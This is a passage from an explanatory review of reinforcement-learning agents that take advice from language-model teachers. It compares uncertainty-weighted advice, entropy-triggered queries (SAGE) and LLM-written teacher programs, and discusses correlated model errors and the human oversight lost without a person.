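| Agent's policy | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The entropy of the teacher's average is 0.91. Dividing it by the highest possible value for five actions, 1.61, gives an uncertainty H of 0.56. The agent then draws its action from a weighted average of the two policies:

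probability = (1 − H) × teacher's probability + H × agent's probability

This gives 0.44 × 0.34 + 0.56 × 0.60 = 0.49 for turning right and 0.44 × 0.60 + 0.56 × 0.20 = 0.38 for moving forward. The agent is therefore more likely to turn right, although the teacher assigns a higher probability to moving forward. With only the first pass, H would have been 0.32 and the probability of moving forward 0.66.

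The weight depends only on the teacher's uncertainty, so the rule doesn't reduce the agent's reliance on its teacher as the agent learns. Where H is 0.1, the agent's own policy gets only a tenth of the weight, even if the agent has already mastered the task.

### What the repeated passes added

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison trained each version for 3,040 episodes and compared the areas under the reward curves:

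| Advice | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Weighted by uncertainty, repeated passes | 4,319 |
| Single pass without dropout | 4,240 |
| Weight falls steadily from 1 to 0 | 2,978 |
| None | 938 |

Advice clearly helped, with rewards levelling off at about 1.6 points per episode, compared with 0.4 without it. The repeated passes added only 2%, a difference small enough that it could be chance, since every run used the same random seed.

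The repeated passes also made BERT slightly more likely to be uncertain when its advice was wrong. Its uncertainty exceeded 50% for 80% of the wrong advice, compared with 76% with a single pass. The other 20% still counted for at least as much as the agent's own policy. This measure ignores correct advice, so a teacher that was uncertain about everything would get a perfect score. On a smaller grid, BERT was more accurate (93%), but the agent earned slightly less reward. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison attribute this to BERT's overconfidence, since only 75% of the wrong advice there had an uncertainty above 50%.

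Rewards declined during training when the weight of the advice fell steadily to zero. This suggests that the agent had not learned to perform well without the advice, and that the uncertainty rule did better partly because it never withdrew it.

Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, used the same blend with eight passes. They trained BERT on a route planner's actions, which it matched 99.17% of the time. On a four-by-four grid, the agent succeeded in 99.9% of episodes, compared with 94.0% without dropout and 5.9% without BERT's advice. On an eight-by-eight grid, the figures were 99.7%, 72.3% and 0%.

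However, the agent updated its policy only once every 50 episodes, and on the smaller grid it failed just once in 1,000 episodes. It must have succeeded in at least 49 of the first 50, before it had learned anything, so the success rate mostly measures how well BERT had copied the planner.

These results also come from a single seed, and some are hard to explain. Eight of the nine combinations of dropout rate and number of passes gave almost the same total reward, and the ninth gave less than a third of that. On the larger grid, an agent that began under BERT's full control and gradually took over its own decisions succeeded only once in 1,000 episodes, although BERT's advice should have made the early episodes easy.

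### Asking only when the agent is uncertain

A later system, SAGE, uses the agent's uncertainty instead of the teacher's. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, as the teacher. The agent asks for advice when the entropy of its policy exceeds a threshold, 75% of the maximum in most tasks, and then takes the advised action. PPO trains the agent on the steps it chose itself, while a separate loss trains it to copy the advised actions. The agent asks less often as it becomes more certain.

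The table gives the average peak score over three runs of 100,000 steps. The researchers tested the agents without advice, on layouts not used in training. The teacher was the model Qwen3.5-27B.

| Task | No teacher | Model acts alone | Model teaches agent | Random advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardMaze | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.103 | 0.000 |
| EZPoints | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
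| Fetch | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.122 | 0.059 |
| GoToDoor | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.147 | 0.115 |
| LavaGap | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.688 | 0.000 |

In CardMaze, the agent has to pick the card of the right suit five times in a row. It learned to do this perfectly from a language model that never managed it alone. In LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, it did well without a teacher, and advice made it worse. Copying a wrong action makes the agent more certain of that action, so it is less likely to ask about similar states again.

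Bonetta and colleagues tried to limit the damage by giving less weight to advised actions that seemed to lead to poor rewards, but this did not consistently help. Before the agent has found its first reward, it has little basis for judging the advice.

A model's own score poorly predicted how well it taught. In EZPoints, the agent builds a sum that equals 12 from two playing cards. Gemma3-27B scored −3.4 on this task, well below Qwen, but the agent it taught reached the maximum score of 10.

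The copying step was essential. Without it, agents taught by Qwen scored below 0.07 on all six tasks, and agents with a rule-based teacher designed to be perfect scored no more than 0.02. Unlike Q-learning, PPO is designed to learn from actions the agent's own policy chose. This may be why Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's agent did worse as its advice faded.

SAGE queried the language model on 1.2% to 13.3% of steps. The agent may have followed advice more often, because the program stored each answer and reused it whenever the same state recurred.

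### A language model that writes the teacher

Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, asked the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write a program that recommends an action in every state. Their DQN agent makes the arbiter's three-way choice on a fixed schedule. It takes a random action with probability ε/2, follows the program with probability ε/2, and otherwise uses its own policy. Over the first fifth of training, ε falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so the share of advised steps drops from 25% to 2.5%.

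To test how wrong advice affects the agent, the researchers used a version of UnlockPickup in which the agent has to fetch a box from behind the door. They divided a perfect program into eight skills, such as finding the key, and replaced one or two with random actions. When the search for the box was random, the program alone earned about 0.2 points. The agent it advised learned slowly but eventually earned roughly 0.9, about as much as agents with better advice. With the worst pair of faulty skills, the agent levelled off at about 0.6. An agent without advice stayed near zero. Each result is an average of five runs.

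The agent's performance depended heavily on how it used the program before training. When the agent began by learning Q-values from the program's own actions, it performed well at first, but its performance fell to almost zero between 500,000 and one million steps. By two million steps, it had recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7 in the tests with one faulty skill.

The alternative was to learn only which states were promising. Kadkol and Wong trained one network to imitate the program and another to predict the total reward the imitator would earn from each state. They then used that prediction as the starting Q-value for every action in the state, so the agent began with an estimate of how good each state was but no preference for the program's actions. Its performance did not collapse, and in most tests with one faulty skill it reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps.

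### When to end the advice

Robot systems use other rules for ending the advice. In *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 about 500 recent steps on three occasions. In most tasks, they stopped using its answers after 30,000 training steps, out of a total of up to 500,000. Giving the advice too much weight lowered the success rate, and keeping it for 40,000 steps also tended to make the robot perform slightly worse.

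In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) used the robot's progress to decide when it should get advice. The program queries a pretrained robot-control model less often as rewards improve, then stops permanently. On several simulated tasks, this more than halved the practice the robot needed. But if bad advice prevents any improvement, the program keeps querying the model at the full rate.

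### Asking again may repeat the error

Advise assumes that a teacher's mistakes are independent. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this assumption by collecting 50 answers to each question from several models. In 77% of the results on a set of difficult four-option science questions, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller check found similar overconfidence in newer Claude models.

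Independent mistakes would almost never produce this pattern. If each answer had a separate 40% chance of being the same wrong option, at least 40 out of 50 answers would agree on it less than once in ten million questions. The errors evidently depend on the question, so an agent that asks the same question again mostly gets evidence it already had.

Dropout varies the network as well as the answer, but every version comes from the same training. If BERT has learned a wrong rule thoroughly, all the passes may agree on it. *I-SDPO* (2026) describes a way of training language models that also gives a teacher more weight when its entropy is low, and warns that this "cannot correct a confidently biased teacher". SAGE uses the agent's entropy, which avoids relying on the teacher's certainty but does not show whether the answer is right.

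Consulting several models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Shared errors are a particular problem for an agent that multiplies its teachers' probabilities, as Yamagata and colleagues' agent does.

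Some of Qwen's errors do cancel out when a network learns from many of its answers. In CardMaze, a method that copied Qwen's answers and ignored the reward scored 0.993, although Qwen alone scored zero. For example, a model that picks the right card 40% of the time and each of the three wrong ones 20% of the time would get five in a row only about once in 100 attempts, but a network that learned the model's most common answer would always be right. On the other five tasks, the same copying method scored 0.1 or less. Qwen's mistakes may have been more consistent there, though this method also had only a quarter of the training steps.

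Storing answers can make the problem worse, because if SAGE saves a mistaken answer, the agent gets the same mistake every time it returns to that state, even if the model would have answered correctly the second time. Kadkol and Wong used random actions as errors in their tests, but the programs that Claude wrote from the agent's limited view sometimes went round in circles or alternated between the same few moves. The tests therefore do not show how well the agent copes with the mistakes such a program is most likely to make.

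### What is lost without a person

BERT learned from programs that already computed the best action, and these programs could have advised the agent directly. The experiments show how an agent can use an imperfect copy of a known solution, but not how a model could replace a person on a task that nobody has written a program to solve.

Kadkol and Wong still needed a person to watch what Claude's programs did and describe the faults to Claude, which took about six rounds for the longest task. A person who sees an agent walk into the same wall twice can change the advice, while a fixed model may keep giving the same answer. A person's hesitation, silence or sudden decision to take over can also be informative, and these signals are missing when a model only names an action whenever the agent asks.

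People can also object to behaviour that the reward function does not penalise. For example, an operator who sees a robot scrape the table on its way to a successful grasp can stop it during training. Bonetta and colleagues warn that an agent may pick up a language model's unsafe habits if those habits appear to lead to success, and recommend that people always test the agent before use.
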